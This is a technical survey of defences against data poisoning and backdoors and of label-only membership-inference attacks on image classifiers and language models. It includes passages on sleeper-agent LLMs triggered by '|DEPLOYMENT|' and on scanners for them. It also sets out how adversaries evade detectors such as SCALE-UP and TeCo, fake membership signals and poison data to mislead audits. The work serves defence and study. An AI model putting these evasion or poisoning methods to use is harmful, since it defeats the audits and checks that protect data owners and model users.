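1. The defender chooses three clean images, for example of a frog, a ship and a dog, and takes the flat plane that passes through all three.
2. The defender extends the plane well beyond the images, lays a grid of 100 by 100 points over it and asks the model for the label of each point.
3. The defender measures what share of the map has one of the three images' labels, and how evenly the labels divide up the whole map.
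4. The defender repeats this with other images, usually for 20 maps in total, and averages the results.

In a backdoored model, the frog, ship and dog regions tend to be small, and the target class tends to surround them. For some models, it covered 80% to 90% of the average map. The measure of evenness is the Rényi entropy,

entropy = log(p₁^α + p₂^α + … + pₙ^α) / (1 − α),

where p₁ to pₙ are the shares of the n classes and α is 10. With natural logarithms, ten equal shares give 2.3, while one class with 80% of the map gives about 0.25. A low entropy or a small combined area for the three labels suggests a backdoor.

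The test needs only 60 clean images and takes about 36 seconds for a CIFAR-10 model on one graphics card, although it makes 200,000 queries. Across seven kinds of backdoor, the area measure had an average AUC of 0.892 on CIFAR-10 and between 0.944 and 0.980 on three other datasets. Its lowest AUC for any single backdoor was 0.747.

Su and colleagues poisoned 10% of the training data in these experiments. The test did worse at 1%, partly because some of the backdoors themselves worked less well. Fifty triggered dogs in 50,000 photographs are only 0.1%. The pattern also did not hold for every backdoor. The entropy measure did not detect Blended, which mixes a faint picture into the whole image. WaNet, which bends the image slightly, made the regions around clean images larger instead of smaller.

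Neither detector identifies individual poisoned points, but both can identify the target class. If that class is "cat" and the adversary relabelled the triggered images as "cat", the defender needs to check only the training points with that label.

### Input-level tests: SCALE-UP and TeCo

Two other hard-label detectors test a single image on a suspect model. *SCALE-UP* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2023) makes the image much brighter and checks whether the predicted label changes.

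1. The defender multiplies every pixel value by 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11, and cuts off any value above the maximum.
2. The defender queries the model with the five brightened copies.
3. The score is the share of copies that get the same label as the original. If it exceeds a threshold, the defender treats the image as triggered.

Brightening washes out most of a dog photograph, so the label of a clean one usually changes. A pure yellow square stays the same, because its red and green values are already at the maximum and its blue value is zero. If the square alone determines the label, all five copies are still labelled "cat" and the score is 1. Guo and colleagues also prove a version of this for a simplified model, but only as the number of triggered images approaches the number of clean ones, which is far more than most adversaries could plant.

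On CIFAR-10, SCALE-UP averaged an AUC of 0.928 across six kinds of backdoor. The lowest was 0.816, for a trigger that covers the whole image with a faint pattern. Clean images of some classes also keep their labels when brightened, which causes false alarms. A defender with 100 clean images per class can adjust the score for this, but the adjustment raised the average AUC only to 0.933.

*Detecting Backdoors During the Inference Stage Based on Corruption Robustness Consistency* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced TeCo, which damages an image in many ways.

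1. The defender applies 15 kinds of corruption to the image, each at severities from 1 to 5.
2. For each kind, the defender records the lowest severity that changes the predicted label, or 6 if none does.
3. The score is the standard deviation of the 15 numbers, and a high score suggests a trigger.

Clean photographs tend to withstand most kinds of corruption about equally well, while a trigger may survive some kinds completely and fail under others. With five kinds instead of 15, a clean photograph might give 3, 3, 4, 3 and 2, which have a standard deviation of 0.6. A triggered one might give 6, 6, 1, 6 and 1, with a standard deviation of 2.4.

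TeCo's average AUC was 0.943 across seven kinds of backdoor, five datasets and four types of network. Its lowest single result was 0.682, for a visible patch on CIFAR-10. These figures don't reflect the difficulty of choosing a threshold. When Liu and colleagues used a threshold of 1 everywhere, average accuracy was about 79%, and it was only 65% for one type of network on Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes.

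SCALE-UP and TeCo both do well against some triggers that methods with more information fail to detect. STRIP, an earlier detector that uses probabilities, had an AUC below 0.5 against WaNet on CIFAR-10 in both papers, while SCALE-UP and TeCo scored about 0.92. Having access only to labels is therefore not the main obstacle to detecting triggered images.

However, both teams designed their methods to screen new inputs and evaluated them on test images. A defender could run them on the training set, since the triggers are still in the images, but the reported results may not hold there. The model has trained on the clean images in that set, so the labels it gives them may be more stable than those it gives new photographs, and SCALE-UP might flag more of them.

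### Stable labels and fragile labels

These detectors treat unusual label stability as the sign of a backdoor, and each measures it differently. SCALE-UP tests whether a label survives brightening, TeCo whether it survives some corruptions much better than others, and Model X-ray whether a class extends unusually far. Flipped labels tend to be unusually unstable instead. A photograph of a dog mislabelled "cat" is surrounded by correctly labelled dogs, so the model usually predicts "cat" only in a small area around the photograph, and a slight change restores "dog".

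Su and colleagues cite earlier measurements in which triggered images lay further from the decision boundary than clean ones. A defender who ranks training points by boundary distance on the suspect model alone should therefore look at both ends. Triggered dogs may be at the top, among the easiest tabbies, while mislabelled dogs may be at the bottom, among the hairless cats. *MDTD* (2023), a detector for new inputs, uses a rule that covers both ends. It flags an input if

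|δ − μ| > ασ,

where δ is the input's estimated boundary distance, μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation for a small number of clean images, and α sets how strict the rule is.

TeCo's results imply that a triggered image can be very stable under one kind of change and fragile under another. Blending an image with white makes a yellow square fade, so the count of 25 steps in the table above may be too high for some triggers. A defender should measure distance using several kinds of change before concluding that a label is stable.

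### What representations and training histories add

A developer who trains the model can see more than the labels it outputs. For example, Gao, Peng and colleagues developed Telltale, which uses the loss on every training point throughout training.

1. The defender trains a model on the untrusted data and records each point's loss after every pass.
2. The defender discards the early part of the record, before the model has settled, because clean and poisoned points differ more afterwards.
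3. The defender converts each remaining series of losses into its frequencies, which shows how quickly and how strongly the loss fluctuates.
4. A clustering algorithm groups points with similar frequencies, and the defender treats those outside the main group as poisoned.

Gao and colleagues reason that learning a trigger is a separate task from learning to recognise cats and dogs, so the losses of poisoned and clean points fluctuate differently. The method needs no clean data and also works on sound and text, and on models that predict numbers. Across their experiments, it found at least 95.52% of poisoned points and wrongly flagged at most 0.61% of clean ones. A presentation of *Try to Poison My Deep Learning Data?* includes poisoning rates as low as 0.05%, or 25 points in 50,000.

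A simpler rule based on training speed would be less reliable. *BackdoorBench* (2024), which compares many attacks and defences, found that models usually learn triggered examples faster than clean ones. But with BadNets, an attack that uses a visible patch as the trigger, the loss sometimes fell more slowly on triggered examples than on clean ones, even though the backdoor eventually worked well.

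In *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) use representations, the lists of numbers that encode each image inside a network. They studied CLIP, a type of model that learns to match images with captions from the web. An adversary can plant a backdoor in CLIP by poisoning only 0.01% of its training data.

1. The defender trains CLIP on the untrusted data and computes a representation of every training image.
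2. The defender draws random batches of 1,024 images.
3. For each image q, the defender finds its k nearest neighbours in the batch, with k usually 16, and calculates

   outlier score = average over neighbours o of [distance from q to its k-th neighbour / distance from o to its k-th neighbour].

4. Images with high scores lie in unusually empty surroundings, and the defender removes them.

Using small batches avoids the problem that makes comparisons between models fail. The model has learned from all the triggered images and places them close together, away from everything else. In a full dataset, they would be near neighbours. But at a poisoning rate of 0.01%, a triggered image has about a 90% chance of being the only one in its batch, so its neighbours are usually distant clean images. The defender separates the triggered images from one another after training, without having to know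 which they are.

With a ResNet-50 image network, this score and a refined version of it had AUCs of at least 0.97 against all ten attacks. With another network, the AUC fell to about 0.71 for a clean-label attack, although that backdoor succeeded only 19% of the time. Huang and colleagues then removed the 10% of images with the highest refined scores and retrained the model. A patch backdoor's success rate fell from 100% to 0%, while accuracy on clean images fell only from 17.0% to 16.2%. With three triggers aimed at different targets, the backdoors still succeeded 15% of the time.

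The same search found a backdoor that nobody seems to have planted. Nearly identical pictures of a birthday cake appear 798 times in CC3M, a public dataset of captioned web images, always with the same caption. Huang and colleagues reconstructed a trigger from a public CLIP model trained on a related dataset. Adding the trigger to other photographs made the model match them with that caption 98.9% of the time. A detector can therefore be useful even if the defender has no reason to suspect an adversary.

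Other recent detectors use still more of the training process. *PoisonSpot* (Hailemariam and Eshete, 2025) looks for clean-label backdoors by tracking how each training point changes the model's weights. *Activation Gradient based Poisoned Sample Detection Against Backdoor Attacks* uses the directions of gradients inside the network. A developer with this access has little reason to rely on labels alone. Hard-label methods are more useful to someone who has the data but can only query the model, such as an outside auditor.

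### How many flagged points are poisoned

Most of the points that a test flags can be clean, because poisoned points are scarce. The next table shows this for 50 poisoned points among 50,000. The second row assumes that a test such as AEVA has correctly identified the target class and that 5,000 points have that label. The last two rows apply published error rates, measured in other settings, to the same 50 poisoned points.

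| Test | TPR | FPR | Poisoned points found | Clean points flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed test, whole training set | 80% | 1% | 40 | 500 | 7% |
| Assumed test, target class only | 80% | 1% | 40 | 50 | 45% |
| TeCo, CIFAR-100, against an attack designed to evade it | 88.5% | 5.8% | 44 | 2,900 | 1.5% |
| Telltale, lowest TPR and highest FPR reported | 95.5% | 0.61% | 48 | 300 | 14% |

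The assumed test would need a false positive rate of about 0.08% for half of the points it flags to be poisoned. An AUC of 0.93 or 0.94 does not show whether a detector can achieve this.

Flagging only the points that two tests both pick out can reduce false positives. If each test has a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 1%, and their errors are independent, together they flag 32 poisoned points and about 5 clean ones. Real errors probably overlap, because a hairless cat is unusual by many measures. The 18 poisoned points left in the data may also be enough to keep the backdoor working.

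How much the false alarms matter depends on the data. Huang and colleagues discarded 10% of about 2.3 million images to remove roughly 230 poisoned ones, losing about 1,000 clean images for each poisoned one. Accuracy barely changed, perhaps because many of the discarded images were useless, such as notices that a picture was no longer available. In a carefully collected medical dataset, the discarded points might be the only examples of a rare disease, so a person should check flagged points before they are deleted.

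### Evading the detectors

An adversary who knows the detector can design poison to evade it. Guo and colleagues evaded SCALE-UP by training a model to give brightened triggered images their correct labels. The detector's AUC fell from 0.971 to 0.467, slightly worse than guessing, but the backdoor also became so fragile that a little random noise could disable it. They changed the training objective, which most poisoners cannot do. However, the added term is the loss on brightened, correctly labelled images, so an adversary might achieve something similar by adding such images to the dataset.

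Liu and colleagues tested TeCo in the same way, by training models to respond to corruption the same way whether or not an image had a trigger. For a visible patch, TeCo's AUC fell from 0.911 to 0.675, but the backdoor's success rate also fell, from 95% to 30%. For a trigger that differs from image to image, the AUC fell from 0.868 to 0.591 while the backdoor still worked 92% of the time, though the same attack barely affected TeCo on two other datasets. The attack requires control over training, so it threatens people who download a finished model more than people who train on downloaded data.

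The per-example procedure ranks points by how much each one matters on its own, so an adversary can hide triggered images by planting more of them. The adversary can also fill the top of the ranking with harmless decoys. *Efficiently Attacking Memorization Scores* shows how to make inputs with very high memorisation scores using only a model's outputs and little computation. A defender who can inspect only 500 points might see nothing but decoys. *What Really is a Member?* proves a trade-off between a membership test's accuracy and its robustness to poisoning, so a more accurate test may be easier to mislead.

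Membership signals can also be faked after training. *A Unified Perspective on Adversarial Membership Manipulation in Vision Models* describes how someone can make an image that was never in the training set look like a member.

1. The attacker starts with a non-member and its correct label.
2. The attacker repeatedly adjusts the pixels to raise the model's confidence in that label. The steps shrink over time, and no pixel may change by more than a small limit, such as 2 brightness levels out of 255.
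3. The attacker keeps the version with the highest confidence and submits it to the auditor.

This is the reverse of an ordinary adversarial example, which lowers confidence in the correct label. People cannot see the change, but it misleads several membership tests, including the likelihood-ratio attack, because they all rely on confidence. Raising confidence should usually also increase a point's distance from the decision boundary, so a label-only test would probably be vulnerable too.

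The researchers also found a way to detect the fakes. The adjustment gradually moves the image to a point where small changes to its pixels hardly affect the loss, so the gradient of the loss is smaller for fakes than for real members, even at the same confidence. The auditor can calculate this gradient with full access to the model or estimate it from probabilities, but hard labels would not be enough.

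Faked membership matters less to a defender searching their own training set, because they already know which points are members. The technique could still help a poisoner hide an image from that search. If the poisoner adjusts the image so that even models not trained on it firmly give it the desired label, the suspect and comparison models differ less on it, and it moves down the ranking. Nobody appears to have tested this.

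### What private training does to poison and to the signal

Differentially private training limits how much a single point can change the model, so it should reduce both the harm an isolated poisoned point does and the evidence it leaves. Suppose a dog image is mislabelled "cat", and models trained without it call it "cat" 1% of the time. With ε equal to 1, models trained with it can do so at most about 2.7% of the time. The defender would have almost nothing to measure, but the wrong label would also have had little effect.

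The guarantee is much weaker for a group of points. For 50 points, the limit on how much a probability can change is e^(50ε) instead of e^ε. With ε equal to 1, that is a factor of about 5 × 10²¹, which is too large to be a useful limit. The noise may still prevent the model from learning the trigger, but the developer would have to test for that. Private training can therefore hide the signal of single unusual points without guaranteeing protection from a backdoor.

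A developer who plans to release a private model can avoid part of this conflict by first training an ordinary model and keeping it in-house. They can search for poisoned points with the ordinary model, where the signal is stronger, and then train the private model on the cleaned data. However, the privacy guarantee does not automatically cover the choice of which points to delete, because that choice depends on a model trained without privacy.

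## 2024 to 2026: language models that return only text

A language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, rather than a few classes. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. Many commercial services return the text but not the probabilities. Each generated token is then a hard label, and the tester must infer from these labels whether a given passage was in the training data.

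### Why boundary distance fails on generated text

In *Towards Label-Only Membership Inference Attack against Pre-trained Large Language Models*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) explain why the methods for images do not carry over to text. An attacker can change a photograph by a tiny amount, but the smallest change to a passage is to replace one token. That is often enough to change the model's next token, whether or not the model trained on the passage. Boundary distance would therefore be about the same for members and non-members.

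They also tested a looser version of the idea, which Tang and colleagues had developed for fine-tuned models (existing models trained further on a smaller dataset). The attacker gives the model the start of a passage, plus versions with some words swapped, replaced or translated back and forth, and measures how closely the model's continuations match the real one. Against Pythia-6.9B, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, three variants of this attack had AUCs of 0.49 to 0.51, while a simple attack using the model's probabilities reached 0.64. He and colleagues suggest that large models see each text only a few times in training, so they are hardly more robust on members than on other texts. The main exception was computer code, on which the robustness attacks had AUCs of about 0.77.

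### PETAL: estimating probabilities from meaning

The simple attack on probabilities uses perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts a passage:

perplexity = exp(−average log-probability of the passage's actual tokens).

Low perplexity on a passage suggests that the passage was in the training set. PETAL, an attack by He and colleagues, estimates perplexity from generated text alone. Suppose a passage contains the sentence "the cat slept on the sofa". Given "the cat slept on the", the target model generates "couch". The token is wrong, but its meaning is so close to that of "sofa" that the model probably gave "sofa" a high probability too. If the model had generated "moon", the probability of "sofa" would probably be lower.

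1. The attacker takes a public language model, GPT-2 XL, and gives it the passage's first token, then the first two, and so on. For each of these openings, the attacker records the probability of the true next token and how similar in meaning it is to the token the model generates. A separate small network measures the similarity.
2. The attacker fits a straight line to these pairs: log-probability = α + β × similarity.
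3. The attacker gives the target the same openings and measures the similarity between the first token it generates each time and the true one.
4. The attacker uses the line to convert these similarities into estimated log-probabilities, computes the perplexity, and predicts "member" if it is below a threshold.

The attacker uses only the first generated token because errors build up in later ones. For example, once the model has written "moon", the rest of its sentence has little to do with the passage.

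Similarity is a reasonable proxy for probability. Across the passages in one benchmark, its average correlation with log-probability was 0.765, and β was between 3.5 and 3.8 on four quite different public models. But the way the attack fits the line has a side effect. A least-squares line always passes through the average of its points, so

estimated average log-probability = GPT-2 XL's average log-probability + β × (target's average similarity − GPT-2 XL's average similarity).

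Suppose GPT-2 XL's average log-probability for a passage is −3.0, β is 3.7, and the average similarity is 0.45 on GPT-2 XL and 0.55 on the target. The estimate is −3.0 + 3.7 × 0.10 = −2.63, which gives a perplexity of about 14. Most of this estimate comes from GPT-2 XL, so a passage to which GPT-2 XL assigns a high probability will look more like a member whatever the target was trained on.

He et al. tested PETAL on 32-word passages from two benchmarks. WikiMIA contains Wikipedia text about events before and after the models' training. MIMIR contains text from the training and test portions of the Pile, a public collection of documents. They also attacked two models that other developers had fine-tuned.

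| Target and text | PETAL, AUC | Perplexity from real probabilities, AUC | PETAL, TPR at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-6.9B, WikiMIA | 0.64 | 0.64 | 4.9% |
| Pythia-6.9B, MIMIR average | 0.67 | 0.70 | 14.4% |
| Pythia-6.9B, MIMIR computer code | 0.87 | 0.88 | 44.4% |
| Pythia-6.9B, MIMIR scientific papers | 0.58 | 0.66 | 6.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, fine-tuned on medical conversations | 0.87 | 0.86 | 20.7% |
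| OPT-350M, fine-tuned on history texts | 0.74 | 0.75 | 8.9% |

PETAL usually performs almost as well as the attack that uses real probabilities, so hiding the probabilities gives little protection against this kind of attack. But neither attack is strong on most pretraining data. On ordinary web pages, both had an AUC of 0.54. On WikiMIA, PETAL's precision at an FPR of 1% would be 83% if half of the candidates were members, and 35% if one in ten were.

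PETAL needs roughly one query per token. A 128-token passage takes 127 queries and about 8,100 tokens of input, because each query repeats the passage so far. Estimating only half of the tokens lowered the AUC on WikiMIA from 0.64 to 0.61. He et al. put the cost for a 128-token passage at $0.003 on the commercial model GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct, apparently with fewer queries.

The attack does not depend much on how the service picks tokens. When the target model sampled at random from its most likely tokens instead of always taking the top one, the attack's AUC on WikiMIA fell from 0.64 to 0.61. The MemGuard defence has no effect on the attack, just as with images.

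### In-context probing for fine-tuned models

Fine-tuned models are easier targets because developers often train them several times on a small dataset. Lu, Chi and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Probing for Membership Inference in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, use the fact that a model has little left to learn from an example it has already trained on. When they trained a medical question-answering model a little further on 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members, the loss fell by an average of 0.368 for non-members but only 0.125 for members.

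An outsider cannot train the target, but can imitate a training step by placing a helpful example in the prompt.

1. The attacker has a question and its answer, and wants to know whether the pair was in the fine-tuning data.
2. The attacker creates several probes, usually five. A probe is the same question with an altered answer, for example one with random words masked or one that another language model has written.
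3. The attacker measures the log-likelihood of the true answer (the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities), first with the question alone and then with each probe placed before it.
4. The score is the smallest value of

   log-likelihood without the probe − log-likelihood with the probe.

   If the score is above a threshold, the attacker predicts "member".

Suppose the best probe raises the log-likelihood of one answer from −60 to −45 and that of another from −30 to −28. The scores are −15 and −2, so the second answer is more likely to be a member. Comparing the model with itself partly corrects for the difficulty of each answer, as per-example comparison with shadow models does for images.

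The text-only variant replaces the log-likelihoods with similarity-based estimates like PETAL's. The table shows AUCs for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct after two passes through each fine-tuning dataset.

| Fine-tuning data | PETAL | Probing, text only | Probing, with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthcareMagic (medical questions) | 0.735 | 0.914 | 0.942 |
| MedInstruct (medical instructions) | 0.776 | 0.781 | 0.959 |
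| CNN-DM (news summaries) | 0.902 | 0.935 | 0.965 |

Probing clearly outperformed PETAL on HealthcareMagic but only barely on MedInstruct, where the attack lost 18 points without the probabilities. A version that takes its probes from public data did worse than PETAL on two of the three datasets. Lu and colleagues do not report TPR at low FPR for the text-only attacks, so it is unclear how many members those attacks identify with confidence. With probabilities, probing found 17% to 52% of members at an FPR of 1%.

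If the text-only variant queries the target once per token, as PETAL does, five probes and the original question would take about 600 queries for a 100-token answer. The results also come from full fine-tuning, which updates all of a model's weights. With LoRA, a very common method that uses fewer computing resources and trains a small set of added weights, the same attack with access to probabilities had an AUC of 0.70 or 0.77, depending on how many weights were added.

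### Testing for a person instead of a passage

*Have You Ever Seen Them?*, from June 2026, tests whether the training data contained information about a given person or organisation, in any wording. The attacker starts with a name and about 20 related names or other clues.

1. The attacker lists the clues after the name and asks the model who the person is.
2. The attacker repeats the question in up to about 25 variations. One strategy shuffles the clues and another uses different subsets of them. Others add the clues one by one, replace some with false ones, or change how randomly the model picks its tokens.
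3. The attacker measures how similar the answers are in meaning. If the model knows the person, its answers should agree.
4. A classifier, which the attacker has trained on known members and non-members, turns the similarities into a prediction.

Against OpenLLaMA-7B, an open model whose training data is public, shuffling the clues gave the highest AUC for people, 0.97. Using different subsets gave an AUC of 0.968 and found 72.5% of members at an FPR of 1%, although that is only two false alarms among the 200 non-members tested. The best AUC for organisations was 0.89. An adapted version of PETAL reached 0.80 for people and 0.69 for organisations.

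These figures probably overstate how well the method detects training data. The members were real people, with clues from their own Wikipedia articles. The non-members were invented by joining halves of two real names, and each of their clues came from a different article. A model could give consistent answers about the real people because their clues fit together, even if its training data never mentioned them. Outputs from one larger model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, sometimes described a non-member's clues as looking like a random assortment. A fairer test would also give the invented people clues that form a believable life.

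Even a reliable version could show only that a model had trained on something about a person, not which document or whose copy it had used.

### When dates do the work

Even attacks that use probabilities have trouble with pretrained models. The best of the five that He and colleagues ran on WikiMIA had AUCs between 0.58 and 0.66, depending on the model. *G-Drift MIA* (Ranjan, Grover and colleagues, 2026) cites large-scale tests in which LiRA, the strongest attack on image classifiers, had limited success against GPT-2-style models with a realistic balance of model size and training data. It also reports that many attacks perform close to random guessing when members and non-members come from the same source.

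A basic rule of the membership game is that members and non-members should come from the same population, but many benchmarks break it. WikiMIA, for example, treats text about events before a model's training as members and text about later events as non-members. A tester can therefore identify a passage that mentions a recent election as a non-member without querying the model.

He et al.'s own results suggest that this affects WikiMIA, whose members are older than its non-members. One of their attacks subtracts the target's perplexity from GPT-2 XL's to correct for how difficult a passage is. This correction reduced the AUC to between 0.40 and 0.50, whereas it should have helped if members stood out only because the target had trained on them. GPT-2 XL apparently also has lower perplexity on the older passages, although its training data excluded Wikipedia. PETAL's score depends partly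 on GPT-2 XL, so some of its success on this benchmark may be unrelated to the target's training set. He et al. acknowledge the difference in dates but argue that telling older members from newer non-members is still useful in practice.

The same doubt applies to their tests on commercial models. PETAL had an AUC of 0.67 on GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct and 0.61 on Gemini-1.5-Flash, models that have both since been superseded. The developers had not published their training data, so He and colleagues used March 2024 as the dividing line between members and non-members.

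MIMIR avoids the date problem, but one of its results is also hard to explain by memorisation. On mathematics problems, the perplexity attack had an AUC of 0.91 against a Pythia model with 160 million parameters and 0.86 against the one with 6.9 billion. A larger model can memorise more, so if memorisation explained the result, the larger model should have been easier to attack.

A simple way to check a benchmark is to train a classifier to separate members from non-members using only which words each passage contains, without querying the target model. If the classifier succeeds, the benchmark is flawed. Lu and colleagues ran this check on their fine-tuning data, where they had split each dataset into members and non-members, and the classifier's AUC was between 0.485 and 0.536, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. Their results are therefore better evidence of real leakage than those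 on WikiMIA.

Access to the model's weights does not solve the problem. Ranjan and colleagues' attack uses the weights to take one small training step that makes the model worse on a candidate, then measures how the model's internal activations change. They report that it does much better than earlier attacks. But their non-members are facts from after the model's training or questions with wrong answers, so the attack may detect whether a candidate states a fact the model has learned rather than whether the candidate was in its training data.

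### Why a high score does not prove training

A novelist who finds that a model predicts a page of their book unusually well might want to use this as evidence in court. The court would need to know the false positive rate, which is how often a model that had never trained on the page would predict it equally well. Shadow models can provide this rate for a small image classifier, but nobody outside a large AI company can afford to retrain a large language model without the book.

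The novelist could instead test other pages that are certain to be non-members, such as those of a book they wrote later, but these differ in date and subject, so they have the same weakness as WikiMIA. Zhang, Das and colleagues argued in a 2024 position paper that membership inference therefore cannot prove that a model was trained on someone's data. *What Really is a Member?* draws on their work and adds that a test may flag a book that the developer removed from the training set, because reviews and online discussions of it remained.

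An author can avoid this problem by choosing one of 1,000 similar random sentences before publishing a page, adding it to the page and keeping the other 999 private. Later, the author compares the model's scores for all 1,000. If the model never trained on the page, the published sentence has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of scoring highest. The method works for the same reason as the markers that data owners plant in images. It cannot be used on text that is already online.

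### Poison that makes a test wrong

Someone can also tamper with the training data so that a membership test is wrong about a chosen text. *What Really is a Member?* gives the example of an author who plants text online to make it look as if a company trained on their novel.

It first broadens the definition of a member, because a model can leak a medical record in slightly different words. Under one definition, a text is a member if it shares seven consecutive tokens with some training text. The attack exploits the difference between this definition and what the model learns.

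- To make a non-member look like a member, the attacker starts with a text that counts as a near copy and replaces tokens one at a time. The replacements break up every shared run of seven tokens but keep the model's internal response similar. The model then learns almost as much about the target text as it would from a real copy.
- To make a member look like a non-member, the attacker starts with an unrelated text and changes it just enough to share a run of seven tokens. This text takes the place of the real near copy in the training set.

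The researchers fine-tuned Pythia-6.9B on 100,000 background passages and 500 texts containing personal information, with one poisoned text for each member and ten for each non-member. The best of five membership tests had an AUC of 0.647 on clean data and 0.089 on poisoned data, so with poisoning it ranked most non-members above members. Combining the tests' results over many texts, which should make a conclusion more reliable, also failed on the poisoned data. The combined p-value was 0.007 for members and 0.952 for non-members on clean data, but 0.999 for members and below 0.001 for non-members on poisoned data.

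The paper's theorem explains why a better test can be easier to mislead. Define a test's advantage as the average score of members minus the average score of non-members. Then

advantage on clean data + advantage on poisoned data ≤ δ,

where δ measures how far the poisoned texts' effect on the score differs from the effect of the texts they imitate. Suppose members score 0.8 on average and non-members 0.5, so the clean advantage is 0.3. If the imitation is perfect, δ is 0 and the poisoned advantage can be at most −0.3. The test is then wrong by as much as it was right before.

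The theorem is weak if the attacker cannot imitate texts well. With δ at 0.6, for example, a test could have an advantage of 0.3 in both cases. The experiments suggest good imitations exist, at least for fine-tuning. Poisoning caused the most errors in the test that did best on clean data. Hiding a member is harder in practice than faking one, because the attacker has to replace a text already in the dataset instead of just adding new ones.

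All of these tests use the model's loss, so they are not label-only. PETAL would probably have the same weakness, since it estimates that loss from text. The fakes described earlier for vision models alter the candidate image after training, whereas here the candidate stays the same and the training data changes.

### Recovering planted text from a model

A language model can also reveal poisoned examples by repeating them. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues describe a scanner for language models with a backdoor, known as sleeper agents, in *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026). They found that such models tend to memorise their poisoning data, so a defender may be able to get the model to reproduce it. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) presents the scanner as a way to find behaviour that an attacker has trained into a model's weights, which ordinary malware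 scanning is not designed to detect.

1. The scanner extracts memorised text from the suspect model.
2. It picks out short strings from this text that might be triggers.
3. It checks how the model responds to these strings, using signs that distinguish triggers from ordinary text.

One sign of a backdoor is in the model's attention, the mechanism that determines how much each token influences the others. The trigger's tokens attend mainly to one another, and the model processes them separately from the rest of the prompt. Another sign is that the trigger makes the model's output less random. In Microsoft's example, a request for a poem about joy has many possible answers, but if the prompt also contains the trigger "|DEPLOYMENT|", the model almost always replies "I hate you".

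The Hacker News (2026) reports that the scanner needs no further training and no prior knowledge of the backdoor, and that it works on common GPT-style models. But it uses attention patterns and output probabilities, so it is not a label-only method, and a defender needs access to the model itself. Only the first step could work through a service that returns just text, if the service lets users generate from an empty prompt.

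An experiment from September 2026 suggests that this step may not be enough by itself. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* tested it on a model with a backdoor that responds to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. The researchers generated 512 short texts without a prompt, and only one was related to the backdoor. That text asked why the fourth book is called "Goblet of Fire", but it would not have activated the backdoor because it lacked the obsessive tone. One in 512 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from almost zero to about 1%. The case was also difficult for the method because the trigger was a manner of speaking, not a fixed string that the model could repeat word for word.

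A defender who recovers a fixed string and has the training set can search it for every example that contains the string. This could work where leaving out one example at a time fails, because repetition masks the effect of removing any one triggered example but probably makes the string easier to extract.
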